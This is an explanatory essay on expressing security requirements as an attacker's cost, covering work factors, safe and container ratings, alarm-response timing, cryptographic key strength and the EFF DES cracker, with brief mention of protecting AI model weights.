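# Attacker Cost as a Security Requirement: Work Factors and Costed Red-Team Estimates

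## What it means to state security as an attacker's cost

A security requirement specifies what a system must withstand. One way to write it is as the effort an attacker needs to defeat the protection, measured in minutes with power tools, years of computing, or dollars and skilled people. Security specialists call that effort the work factor. The idea underlies safe ratings, the choice of cryptographic key lengths, smart card certification and, more recently, proposed security levels for AI developers.

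Take a hospital that wants to keep outsiders from copying its patient records. Its managers could write the requirement as

- a list of controls: "We encrypt the records, give administrators hardware login keys, and install security updates within 14 days."
- a probability of breach: "The chance that an outsider copies the records in any one year is below 5 percent."
- an attacker's cost: "An outsider with $200,000, six months, a team of three experienced intruders and no account on our network has at most a 5 percent chance of copying the records."

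The great merit of the list of controls is that an auditor can check it item by item, but it leaves out who might attack. Installing updates within 14 days is a decent defence against a thief who relies on published flaws, but no defence against one who has found a flaw the vendor doesn't know about. Robbins, Clem and colleagues (2007), in *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, course material from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, put the missing question as "Secure from whom and with what knowledge, skills, and tools?"

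The yearly probability of breach has a different problem, which is that it combines how hard the hospital is to break into with how many people try. Suppose each serious attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. One attempt a year gives a yearly probability of 5 percent, and three independent attempts give 14 percent, even though the hospital's systems have not changed. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) notes that not every threat results in an attack and not every attack succeeds. The hospital has much more control over whether attacks succeed than over how many criminals target it.

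A requirement stated as an attacker's cost specifies the attacker instead of the number of attempts. A tester could in principle check it by hiring three such people, giving them the money and the six months, and seeing whether they succeed. One trial would not settle a 5 percent figure, but it would be the right kind of evidence. However, the requirement doesn't tell the hospital's engineers what to build, doesn't cover an employee who leaves a backup disk in a taxi, and doesn't estimate how often such attackers turn up or how much harm they would do. A glossary from the University at Albany (2019) defines risk assessment as identifying hazards and then evaluating both their likelihood and their potential harm. An attacker's cost is one input to the likelihood and has no bearing on the harm.

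### Work factor and its units

Shirey gives two definitions of work factor. For computer systems, it is the effort or time that a potential intruder can be expected to spend to penetrate a system or defeat a countermeasure, "when using specified amounts of expertise and resources". For cryptography, it is the computing power and time needed to break a cryptographic system. IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* entry, which its compilers adapted from a US government glossary, also requires the expertise and resources to be specified. Under this condition, an estimate of "six weeks" is a work factor only if it also states the attacker's expertise and equipment.

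The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a closely related term, *strength of function*, for the minimum effort "assumed necessary" to defeat a security function by attacking its mechanism directly. This minimum is the effort along the attacker's best route, whereas expected effort averages over good and bad luck. Strength of function also covers only direct attacks, so a lock's rating would not account for a burglar entering through the window beside the door.

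Attacker cost is usually measured in time, money, expertise and access. Cryptographers add computation, which converts into time and money at the going price of machines. The other units are harder to convert. Money can hire people and rent equipment, but it may not secure someone with ten years' experience of one manufacturer's control systems by next week, and the price of a server-room badge depends on who is guarding the door. *Schneider on Security* lists funding, talent, time and organisational support as resources that make an attacker more dangerous, and notes that motivation or passion can substitute for funding. A dollar estimate would record zero wages for a volunteer who works nights for a cause.

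Attackers also risk getting caught. *Measuring Cyber Security and Information Assurance* (Bartol, Bates and colleagues, 2009), a survey sponsored by the US Department of Defense, reports that a Sandia red team describes an attack by the skill and time it requires and the probability that the defender detects it. If the defender detects the attack, the attacker may lose a tool or a foothold, or go to prison. Most dollar figures leave out this risk. They also tend to leave unclear whether the attacker has to buy everything or already owns the tools and pays only the marginal cost of one more operation.

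### Shannon, and Saltzer and Schroeder

The mathematician Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) contains an early exact statement of the idea. According to Diffie (2015), the paper grew out of a then-classified report that Shannon wrote in 1945. Shannon defined a cipher's "work characteristic", W(N), as the work needed to find the key from N intercepted letters of enciphered text, averaged over all messages and all keys. He suggested measuring it in man-hours.

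Shannon's W(N), the average work needed to find the key from N letters of ciphertext, is high when there is barely enough text to determine the key. It falls quickly as N grows, then levels off near a minimum. Shannon considered a cipher good in practice if W(N) stayed high enough, up to the number of letters the sender expected to transmit with one key, to stop the enemy or at least delay the solution until the information was stale. His requirement therefore already included a limit on how much text the attacker has and a point after which a solution no longer matters.

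Shannon also saw that the work needed to break a cipher depends on the method of attack. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and trying a million of them per second would take trillions of years. An analyst instead guesses one letter and checks the guess against how often that letter occurs in English, which can rule out a large share of the keys at once. If every test halved the remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough. He concluded that a designer must "maximize the minimum amount of work the enemy must do", and that minimum covers all methods of attack, including those that nobody has published yet.

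In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, applied the idea to computer systems, crediting it to analysts of physical security. Their principle was to compare the cost of circumventing a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. If the attacker must type each one at a terminal, at one every ten seconds, say, trying them all takes 53 days of uninterrupted typing, and the password may be adequate. An attacker whose computer can try a million a second finishes in under half a second. Whether the password is adequate therefore depends on the attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principle applied only imperfectly to computers, because an attacker usually gets in through an error, and nobody can predict when one will be found.

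### The five parts of a complete requirement

Put together, these conditions give a requirement of the following form:

An attacker with budget B, time T, skills S and starting access A succeeds with probability at most p.

Strictly, the bound P(success | *a*) ≤ p has to hold for every plan of attack *a* that an attacker with B, T, S and A could carry out. This is Shannon's minimum over methods again. It makes the requirement demanding because a defender who has watched one plan fail has evidence about that plan, but the bound has to cover all of them.

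B is everything the attacker can spend on one operation: wages, rented computers, travel, bribes and exploits. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access. The most sought-after exploits are zero-days, which use flaws that the vendor and defenders do not yet know about. The flaws themselves are also called zero-days. Attackers who cannot write an exploit can sometimes buy one, so B and S overlap, and whoever writes the requirement should state which purchases it allows.

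T is calendar time, not hours of labour. Five people working for one month cost about the same in wages as one person working for five, but over five months the defender installs updates, replaces machines and has more chances to notice the attack. A ranges from no access, through a customer's account or a contractor's login, to an employee's desk inside the building. A change in A can matter more than a doubling of B, since an outsider may spend much of the money getting a first login.

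The remaining term, p, applies to a single operation rather than a year, and it is meaningless until success is defined. The definition must specify whether the attacker has to copy all the records or only one, and whether the operation still counts as a success if the hospital notices within an hour. Robbins and colleagues hold that an assessment based on adversaries has to account for their motivation, goals, knowledge, skills, tools and means. Most of these fit into B, S and A, and the goal belongs in the definition of success. Motivation is not represented, so a requirement of this form treats weakly and strongly motivated attackers the same if their resources match. For simplicity, standards writers often define a handful of named attacker classes, each with fixed values of B, T, S and A, as the research organisation RAND does for AI developers.

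### Why "$1 million to break" is one point on a curve

Hold T, S and A fixed and let the spending vary. The probability of success as a function of what the attacker spends is the success curve. Here are two, with invented numbers:

| Attacker spends | Success against System X | Success against System Y |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| $200,000 | 20% | 1% |
| $1 million | 50% | 50% |
| $5 million | 70% | 95% |
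| $10 million | 75% | 99% |

Both systems "cost $1 million to break" if the phrase means that an attacker with that budget has an even chance of success. But an attacker with $200,000 is twenty times as likely to get into X as into Y. System X might belong to a company where a careless employee sometimes opens a malicious email, but the valuable data sits on a few isolated machines that resist nearly every other attack. System Y might have no cheap way in, but also no final layer of defence that resists most attacks.

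Y would meet the hospital's requirement of at most a 5 percent chance of a successful attack at $200,000, and X would not. But an attacker with $10 million would fail 25 percent of the time against X and only 1 percent of the time against Y. Which system is more secure therefore depends on the attacker's budget. The low end of the curve matters most when there are many similar targets. An attacker who spends $200,000 on each of ten independent companies has an 89 percent chance of at least one success if all ten resemble X, and about 10 percent if they resemble Y.

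"$1 million" could also mean the average cost, the cheapest success on record, or the amount that makes success nearly certain. For System Y, a 99 percent chance of success costs fifty times as much as a 1 percent chance, so a single price quoted without p could refer to any point in that range.

The same problem turns up in pure guessing, where everything can be calculated. Pliam (1998) showed in *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology* that work factor, guesswork and entropy (the standard measure of unpredictability, in bits) are different quantities, and that it is a mistake to read entropy as a measure of work. Suppose that half of all users choose the same password and the rest choose evenly among a million others. An attacker who knows this has a 50 percent chance of success with a single guess. The average number of guesses needed to find a user's password is about 250,000.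 The entropy is about 11 bits, which corresponds to some 2,000 equally likely passwords. One guess, 2,000 and 250,000 are all correct figures for the same system, but only the success curve is much use to a defender who cares about the first few guesses.

### Cost, value and loss

An attack's cost is also separate from its value to the attacker. Against System X, spending $50,000 for a 5 percent chance of success or $200,000 for a 20 percent chance works out to $1 million per expected success, and every larger budget in the table costs more per success. A thief who could sell the stolen records for $300,000 would lose money on average at every listed level of spending. Against System Y, the lowest cost in the table is $2 million per expected success. Shirey notes in the entry on vulnerabilities that a flaw may be tolerable if attacks on it are very difficult, and that even an easily exploited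 flaw may be tolerable if the attacker sees little benefit. Someone will probably have a motive to use an attack that is easy, well understood and usable against a widely deployed system. This reasoning works best for thieves seeking profit and less well for Schneider's passionate attackers, or for a government that values the records for reasons other than their market price.

The defender's expected loss is a third quantity. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone attacks System X with $200,000, the attack succeeds 20 percent of the time, and a breach costs the hospital $20 million in lawsuits and repairs, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × $20 million, or $400,000 a year. The attacker's $200,000 and the thief's $300,000 are not factors in that product, but they affect it indirectly by influencing how many people decide to try. The Sandia measures that Bartol and colleagues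 describe also separate consequences, which include deaths and downtime, from the skill and time an attack takes.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The cost of stealing them, the thief's gain and the harm to others can differ widely. A copy might cost a few million dollars to steal, save a rival far more than that in development, and harm people who have no connection with the company. The company therefore cannot judge from the cost of the theft alone whether that cost is high enough.

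### Who produces the numbers

A defender can find points on the curve for a whole organisation by paying people to attack it. NIST defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack against an enterprise in order to improve its defences. A penetration test is usually narrower. Testers look for exploitable flaws within an agreed scope and time, without imitating anyone in particular. In adversary emulation, a red team copies the known methods of a particular attacker, such as one criminal group. Robbins and colleagues list penetration testing as one of eight types of red teaming, but many practitioners treat the two as separate.

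Turning red-team exercises into a work factor is difficult. Between 1999 and 2003 DARPA, the US military's research agency, studied a measure called Red Team Work Factor. Bartol and colleagues report that the Sandia team considered the measure but rejected it because it was unstable, hard to reproduce and inaccurate about real adversaries' costs. The team instead recorded the skill level, number of people, tools and techniques of the attacker it had modelled.

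## Safes and doors rated by how long they resist attack

Sandia's red-team work factor results were not reproducible. Safe testers get closer to a repeatable number, mainly because they fix most of the attack in advance. They set the number of attackers and the tools they can use, and they count only the time a tool is working on the safe. The rating depends on how long the safe resists.

The testers also get help that few burglars have. Under the European standard EN 1143-1, they study drawings showing the locks, bolts, joints, holes and any areas of special protective material, and they may make exploratory attacks first. The rules, which Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces from the 2012 European edition, require the team to use the tools and plan most likely to give the lowest result. This puts Shannon's minimum over all methods into practice, but only for the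 methods the team can think of.

The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so fitting a drill bit beforehand or clearing away debris doesn't count. Dean Safe's *Truth About TL Ratings*, a dealer's guide, describes the same convention in American tests, where the clock stops while the testers replace a broken bit. The trade calls the result net working time. A burglar has to do the uncounted work too, so a 15-minute safe can take much longer than 15 minutes to open. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) gives a more extreme example, in which a US government container rated at zero minutes against force may take an hour or longer to open under field conditions.

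### The UL classes

The main American standard is UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011, reaffirmed 2020), from the testing company UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories. It sorts combination-locked safes into classes named for the attacks they resist. TL means that the safe resists tools, TR adds cutting torches and TX adds explosives. The number in the name is the resistance time in minutes, and X6 means that testers may attack any of the six sides instead of only the door and front face. Liberty Safe's *What Do Safe Ratings Mean*, a manufacturer's guide, lists the same times and surfaces for each class.

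| Class | Attack | Net working time | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Tools | 15 minutes | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | Tools | 30 minutes | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and torches | 30 minutes | Door and front face |
| TL-15X6, TL-30X6 | Tools | 15 or 30 minutes | All six sides |
| TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 | Tools and torches | 15, 30 or 60 minutes | All six sides |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | 60 minutes | All six sides |

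The tools in a TL test include carbide drills, abrasive cutting wheels, power saws and pressure devices, as well as ordinary hand tools. Two people carry out the attack, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. Gun safes and other residential containers fall under UL 1037, which has much easier tests. At its lowest level, one technician attacks the container for five minutes with common hand tools, according to UL Solutions' *Anti-Theft Device Testing and Certification*.

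A TL-30 rating specifies most of the five-part requirement from the previous section. The tool list stands in for B, T is 30 minutes of working time, S is a pair of experienced testers, and A is unhindered access to the safe. The rating doesn't specify p. A design that two experts would open within 30 minutes in one attempt out of five would still have an 80 percent chance of passing a single test. A pass also doesn't show whether the safe would have lasted 31 minutes or three hours.

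### Resistance units and a worked example

EN 1143-1 avoids that last limitation because the testers normally attack until they get in, and the time they needed goes into a formula. They can abandon an attack once continuing could not affect the grade, for instance because it has already taken more effort than an earlier, better attack.

The test defines getting in by whether a rigid block fits through the hole. For *partial access*, one version of the block is a cylinder 125 mm across, enough to let an arm in. For *complete access* the cylinder is 350 mm across, or the team can open or remove the door. The score for each attack, in resistance units (RU), is

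V = (Σt × c) + ΣBV

where Σt is the total working time in minutes, c is the highest *tool coefficient* among the tools used, and ΣBV is the sum of the tools' *basic values*. The coefficient runs from 5 RU per minute for small hand tools through 7.5, 10 and 15 to 35 for the heaviest equipment, which testers may use only on strongrooms and their doors. It represents noise, smoke and anything else that makes someone likely to notice the burglary. The basic value is a one-off charge for the difficulty of obtaining the tool, bringing it to the site and knowing how to use it.

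Suppose that a team drills for seven minutes with a 1,350-watt electric drill, then levers the door open in two minutes with a long crowbar. The drill has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. Its carbide-tipped bit adds 3 and the crowbar adds 7. The result is

V = (9 × 10) + (25 + 3 + 7) = 125 RU.

Safes run from grade 0 to grade X. Grade III requires at least 120 RU for complete access and grade IV requires 180, so this attack allows grade III at best. To earn grade III, the safe must also score at least 80 RU for partial access, and a single lower-scoring attack on a weak spot would bring the grade down. Grade I requires 50 RU for complete access, grade V 270 and grade X 1,350. Standards Malaysia says international banks generally require grade V.

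Resistance units combine time, expertise, equipment and the risk of getting caught, which the previous section called hard to convert into one another. A committee set the conversion rates by judgement, and they have some odd effects. The crowbar's own coefficient is 7.5, but its two minutes count at 10 because the team also used a drill. A team that used only the crowbar would need nearly 16 minutes to reach the same 125 RU. Someone planning how fast guards must arrive would therefore want the minutes and the tools from the test record as well as the grade.

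These values are from the 2012 edition. *Secure storage units* (2019) replaced it, keeping the tool attack and the calculation of resistance values and adding an optional designation, T2. According to the 2012 edition, repeatability depends on the testing team's skill. This problem is much worse for red teams.

### The lock, and entry that leaves no trace

The EN tool test forbids picking the lock or working out its combination without damage. Locks have their own standard, EN 1300, and a safe of a given grade needs one or two locks of a stated class. Testing safes and locks separately keeps the tests manageable, but a burglar can attack whichever is easier.

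Blaze shows how much easier it can be to attack the lock. A common American combination lock uses three numbers from a dial of 100, giving a million combinations. But the mechanism tolerates small dialling errors, and manufacturers tell customers to avoid patterns, so there can be as few as 22,330 distinct recommended combinations. A skilled person doesn't need to try even those, because slight imperfections in the lock make it possible to work out the positions of the wheels inside by using the dial, a technique called manipulation. A lock with three wheels and 66 distinguishable positions on each has 287,496 combinations, but manipulation takes at most 203 trials in the simplest case. Blaze says that it usually takes 30 to 60 minutes and leaves no visible damage, and that most commercial safes have locks of the class vulnerable to it. Better locks are rated to resist an expert for 20 hours.

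US government containers have separate times for different kinds of entry. *Forced* entry leaves obvious damage. *Covert* entry leaves traces that a user would miss but an expert inspection might find, and *surreptitious* entry leaves none. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that approves the containers, offers two classes. The current times, according to the DoD Lock Program of the US Department of Defense, are:

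| Container | Forced entry | Covert entry | Surreptitious entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 | 10 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |
| Class 6 | No requirement | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |

Class 5 vault doors have the same three resistance times as Class 5 containers. A man-minute is one minute of work by one person, so two people who can work at once might use up ten man-minutes in five minutes.

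A cabinet for secrets such as a code book does not need to resist a crowbar, because an owner who finds it torn open can change the codes. But if a spy photographs the book and leaves no trace, the codes stay in use and the spy can keep reading messages. GSA's *Security Containers Contacts* says that Class 5 containers typically hold weapons, funds and jewels, whose loss is just as bad when everyone knows about it.

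### Delay has to outlast detection and response

Ten minutes of resistance is useful only if someone can arrive within that time. A burglar with a weekend and no alarm can open a TL-30 safe.

*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on the design of secure buildings, adds up the time needed to get through each barrier and to move between them, starting from the first point where a sensor detects the intruder. In general, it says, this total should equal the guards' response time. Sandia National Laboratories has a stricter condition, that detection and response together must take less time than the intruder still needs. In symbols,

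delay remaining after the first alarm > time to assess the alarm + time for guards to arrive.

*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US defence document on electronic security, includes an example with a nominal total of 8 minutes 39 seconds and gives ranges for several of the steps. The table below has the same total, using the midpoints of those ranges and assuming 600 feet of open ground crossed at ten feet per second.

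| Step | Time taken | Clock at the end | Delay remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 0:09 | 0:09 | 8:30 |
| Cross open ground | 1:00 | 1:09 | 7:30 |
| Break through the building door | 1:30 | 2:39 | 6:00 |
| Break through a hardened inner door | 3:00 | 5:39 | 3:00 |
| Work inside the room | 3:00 | 8:39 | 0:00 |

Suppose the guards take one minute to check an alarm and five minutes to arrive. If a fence sensor raises the alarm as the intruder climbs over, they arrive at 6:09, with two and a half minutes to spare. If the first alarm comes when the building door gives way, they arrive at 8:39, just as the intruder finishes. If it comes only when the inner door opens, they are three minutes late. The doors are equally strong in all three cases, but only the delay they cause after the alarm gives the guards time to arrive.

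In the third case, keeping the valuables in a TL-15 safe would make the last step take at least 15 minutes instead of three, if the rating holds for this intruder. The guards would then arrive with nine minutes to spare. This means a designer can use a safe's rating to set the required response time for an alarm. Blaze singles out this ability to combine measurements as something information security lacked in 2004.

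Even a safe's 15-minute rating is a lower bound on attack time only if attackers' methods don't improve. Blaze points out that a new tool or technique could cut the time sharply. The rating is also a poor upper bound, because real burglars rarely have laboratory conditions and may need longer.

### How far the comparison with software goes

Bellevue University's blog post *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* proposes a standardised work-factor rating for software, modelled on UL's safe classes. Such a rating would let buyers compare products without having to understand them. Certifiers of smart cards and payment terminals use a similar system that assigns points for attack effort. Software in general differs from safes in several ways that make the idea harder to apply.

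The biggest difference between safes and software is the effort needed for a second attack. After drilling a TL-30 safe in 40 minutes, a team knows where to drill and may open the next identical safe somewhat faster, but somebody still has to carry the drill there and make the hole. Similarly, anyone can learn lock manipulation from a book, but each lock still takes 30 to 60 minutes. With software, most of the effort goes into finding a flaw and writing the exploit, which then works on other copies of the same version in seconds.

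Suppose burgling a safe costs $2,000 in labour and equipment. Burgling 1,000 safes then costs about $2 million. If a software exploit costs $500,000 to develop and $100 to use on each target, a single break-in costs $500,100, but 1,000 break-ins cost an average of $600 each. A rating of "$500,000 to break" would be fair for the first victim but badly misleading for the thousandth, or for anyone whose attacker got the exploit from someone else.

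Safes with electronic locks now have this problem too. Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, quotes the security researcher Omo on two ways to open safes with Securam ProLogic locks. One exploits an unlocking feature meant for locksmiths, needs no special hardware and, judging by the researchers' tests, seems to work on almost any such lock. The steel around the lock is as hard to drill as before, but a burglar who knows this method doesn't need to drill it. Omo and his colleague Rowley say they told the company in the spring of the previous year and kept quiet because of legal threats. Owners therefore had no way of knowing for more than a year that their safes were so much easier to open.

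Safe ratings also rely on tools changing slowly. UL's standard dates from 2011, and EN 1143-1 has had only a few editions since 1997. New attacks do appear, and the 2012 European edition added a test in which the team detonates an acetylene-oxygen mixture inside a cash machine's safe. But a good drill from 2012 is still decent, and Blaze found a 1950s manual on manipulation still relevant half a century later. By contrast, software may be updated every week, and each update can remove the flaw the testers used or introduce one they never saw, so their figure describes an old version.

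A laboratory can buy several identical safes, cut them apart and learn from each. Software is even better suited to this kind of testing, because copies of a product are more alike than safes and cost nothing to destroy. An organisation's network is harder to test this way because there is only one of it, people are using it, and its passwords, staff and connections change during the test.

The last difference is how much time the attacker has. A burglar with a power saw makes noise, and EN 1143-1 awards a safe extra resistance units for that. If nobody detects a network intruder's first login, the intruder can spend months trying different things, with breaks in between. The government's 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry is a closer parallel than TL-30, though even there, Blaze notes, an attacker can often spread the work on a lock over several sessions.

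The rule for guards still applies to a network with good monitoring. Suppose an intruder needs four days to get from a first login to the valuable data, and the defenders need one day to notice and half a day to cut off access, which leaves them two and a half days to spare. However, the four days are based on an estimate of what the intruder has to find out along the way, and an intruder who already has a working exploit for the server that holds the data might need only an hour.

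## Cryptographic strength in bits and why it does not extend to whole systems

Cryptographers can state how much work an attack takes more exactly than people who test safes can, because they can count the steps of an attack without carrying it out. A cipher has *n-bit security* if the best known attack on it needs about 2ⁿ operations. For a good cipher with an n-bit secret key, that attack is brute force, which means trying keys until one decrypts the message into something readable. There are 2ⁿ keys, and on average the attacker finds the right one after trying half of them.

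A bit is either 0 or 1, so each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to search. Ten extra bits make the search about a thousand times longer. But encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes the defender little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, according to *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie et al., 1996).

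Some kinds of cryptography need longer keys than others for the same strength. An attacker can break RSA, a common method for signatures and key exchange, by factoring a large number, and the known factoring methods are much faster than trying every possibility. For elliptic-curve methods, the number of steps in the best known attack on an ordinary computer is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, so a key needs twice as many bits as its strength in bits. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) lists the key lengths that give equivalent strength.

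| Strength in bits | Shared-key cipher | RSA key (bits) | Elliptic-curve key (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or less | Two-key triple DES | 1,024 | 160–223 |
| 112 | Three-key triple DES | 2,048 | 224–255 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256–383 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384–511 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 or more |

The doubling rule applies to bits of strength, not to bits of RSA key length. Between 3,072 and 7,680 bits, an RSA key must grow by an average of 72 bits to double the attacker's work.

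All these figures refer to the best *known* attack. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, calculate that between 2008 and 2016 better algorithms cut the strength of one lattice problem, the kind of mathematics behind several newer encryption methods, by 78 bits. No further progress came in the next nine years. They also list 22 mathematical assumptions that cryptographers have relied on. Researchers had broken ten of them, when the assumptions were between 6 and 22 years old.

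### From bits to dollars

Blaze and colleagues estimated in late 1995 that a $10 custom chip could test 200 million keys per second for DES, which uses 56-bit keys. A company that spent $300,000 on such chips would find a key in about three hours on average, and each key would cost $38 if the machine ran continuously for three years. A $10 million machine would take six minutes per key, but each key would still cost $38 because twice the hardware finds twice as many keys.

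That price comes to about one dollar per thousand trillion keys tried. The table applies it to three key lengths. The last column shows the cost if the price then halved every 18 months for 30 years.

| Key length | Keys tried on average | Cost at the 1995 price | Cost after 30 years of halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | $38 | Under one cent |
| 80 bits | 6.0 × 10²³ | $640 million | $600 |
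| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | $1.8 × 10²³ | $1.7 × 10¹⁷ |

After thirty years of falling computing prices, breaking an 80-bit key would cost no more than a teenager could earn in a summer, but breaking a 128-bit key would still cost more than a thousand years of the world's economic output.

The halving rule comes from work on how long a key length stays adequate. Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, based their recommendations on explicit assumptions that readers could change. Lenstra, in *Key Lengths*, later simplified the method. He starts from the judgement that DES gave commercial users adequate protection in 1982, since so many of them had adopted it. Breaking it then cost about 40 million *dollar-days*, the price of the machine multiplied by the days it has to run. If the cost of a fixed attack halves every 18 months, the defender has to add one bit every 18 months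 to keep up, and the strength needed until year y is

λ(y) = 56 + 2(y − 1982)/3.

By this formula, 80 bits was adequate until 2018, and 86 are needed in 2026. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) compares this with other recommendations for 2026. Lenstra and Verheul's original method gives 90 bits, NIST recommends 112, and the French and German security agencies recommend 128. The highest figure is 42 bits above the lowest, which multiplies the attacker's work by about four trillion. Much of that difference is presumably safety margin, which agencies can set generously because longer keys add so little work for users.

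### The DES-cracking machine

In 1998 a US Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that decrypting one DES message had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers four months, and that the FBI did not have such resources. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had begun investigating in 1997 how cheaply it could build a machine to crack DES, in order to counter similar claims by officials. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives the budget as about $210,000, of which $80,000 went on design and testing and $130,000 on materials. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of them full-time, and volunteers wrote the control software.

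The machine had about 1,500 custom chips. On 13 July 1998 it began work on a message that RSA Laboratories had set as a public challenge, and it found the key 56 hours later, testing an average of 88.8 billion keys per second. The team was somewhat lucky to find the key after testing 24.8 percent of the possibilities. The machine was designed to take 4.5 days on average.

This is a rare chance to compare an estimated work factor with a measured one. EFF says that twice the money buys roughly twice the speed, so $300,000 of materials would have given an average search of about 47 hours. Blaze and colleagues had estimated three hours. The real machine was about fifteen times slower for the same money, though it was a prototype and some of its chips had defects. An error of that size amounts to only about four bits, which a designer can cover with a slightly longer key.

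### What a single number leaves out

The success curve for brute force is a straight line. An attacker who searches 10 percent of the keys has a 10 percent chance of success. An attacker content with a 1 percent chance needs only a fiftieth of the average work, which reduces the strength by between five and six bits. Like "$1 million to break", "128 bits" doesn't specify the success probability p.

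Brute-force search also divides perfectly among machines. EFF (1999) reported that in January 1999 the DES Cracker and volunteers' computers around the world together tested more than 240 billion keys per second and found another DES key in under 23 hours. Adding machines shortened the search without reducing the number of operations needed. Quantum search would benefit less from extra machines. The known quantum method takes about 2^(n/2) sequential steps to search 2ⁿ keys, and a hundred quantum computers sharing the search would finish only ten times sooner. The strength of AES-192 in bits against quantum computers therefore depends on how long the attacker can wait.

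With precomputation, the attacker does most of the computation before the target sends anything. In a method that the cryptographer Martin Hellman published in 1980, the attacker runs through the whole key space once for a message likely to recur, such as a standard file header, and stores a small part of the results. For a 56-bit cipher, finding each later key then takes around 170 billion operations, or two seconds at the DES Cracker's speed if table lookups take no time. The marginal cost of a second key is therefore far below the average cost of a first, as with software exploits.

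Memory is the most serious omission when strength is measured in bits. Triple DES encrypts three times with three 56-bit keys, 168 bits in all, but NIST rates it at 112. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can encrypt the message under all 2⁵⁶ possible first keys and store the results, then decrypt the encrypted form under all 2¹¹² combinations of the other two keys, looking for a match. The stored results would fill more than a million terabytes, and the 112-bit figure does not count this storage. For this reason, Lenstra regards the lower strengths quoted for triple DES as mostly theoretical.

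NIST now says that advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have "brought into question" the use of one number for different types of algorithm. For newer methods it uses five categories defined by comparison. An algorithm belongs in category 3, for instance, if breaking it takes at least as many resources as finding an AES-192 key. The comparison still depends on how one adds up the resources, which Gupta and Rana examine.

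Their main example is ML-KEM-768, a NIST-approved method for agreeing on keys that designers expect to resist quantum computers. NIST puts it in category 3. The best known attack takes about 2¹⁸⁶ units of time and 2¹³² units of memory, whereas searching for an AES-192 key takes 2¹⁹² units of time and almost no memory. On time alone, ML-KEM-768 is six bits weaker than AES-192. If the analyst multiplies time by memory, it has 318 bits and is 126 bits stronger. For anything in between, Gupta and Rana use

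strength of ML-KEM-768 = 186 + 132.18c,

where c is the weight given to memory, from 0 (memory is free) to 1 (memory counts as much as time). The two methods tie when c is about 0.045. Since c is an exponent, this doesn't mean that memory costs 4.5 percent as much as computing time. It means that the analyst multiplies the time by the memory raised to the power 0.045, which makes the attack 64 times as expensive.

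Gupta and Rana also prove that if two methods change places like this, no single ranking of them can be right under every way of counting. The proof is short, and they don't claim it is deep. Their contribution is a procedure for checking whether a given pair of standardised methods has this problem. The paper's figures for the smaller ML-KEM-512 appear inconsistent, since the abstract says a 4 to 5 percent shift is enough, while the body gives 0.120. In practice the reversal affects how the methods are labelled more than how well they protect secrets, because 2¹⁸⁶ and 2¹⁹² operations are equally out of reach.

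### Why a whole system has no strength in bits

Suppose the hospital from the first section encrypts its patient records with AES-128, and its server decrypts them for any doctor who logs in. An outsider can search for the key, at $1.8 × 10²³ in 1995 prices, or trick a doctor into typing a password into a fake login page, for, say, $2,000. At the 1995 price, $2,000 would pay for breaking a key of about 62 bits, so the records are roughly as well protected as they would be by a 62-bit key. Moving to AES-256 would multiply the cost of the key search by 2¹²⁸ but would not change the cost of tricking a doctor.

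Blaze and colleagues compare such attacks to entering a house through an unlocked front door instead of breaking a window, and Lenstra concedes that one may regard choosing key lengths as an academic exercise, since attackers usually do best by exploiting something else. The general rule is that an attacker takes the cheapest path:

cost of breaking the system = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ),

where each C is the cost of one path.

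In cryptography, it is easy to apply the rule that a system is only as strong as its weakest part. If a system protects a 256-bit AES key by encrypting it with AES-128, NIST rates the result at 128 bits, because the attacker will go after the weaker cipher. This rating assumes that the system generates and handles its keys properly, and NIST says that people often break the rules for doing so. Outside cryptography, most attack paths have no rating. Bribes and exploits have prices, but nobody publishes the cost of finding a server that an administrator forgot to update.

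The defender cannot list every attack path. A hospital's network has thousands of programs, accounts and employees, and a path can combine several of them, such as a contractor's old login followed by a badly configured printer. Because an unlisted path may be cheaper than any listed one, the list gives only an upper limit on the attacker's minimum cost, while a security requirement needs a lower limit. Ciphers have this weakness too, since somebody may discover a better attack, but thousands of cryptographers have spent decades attacking AES. A single hospital's network has had no comparable scrutiny, and it changes from month to month.

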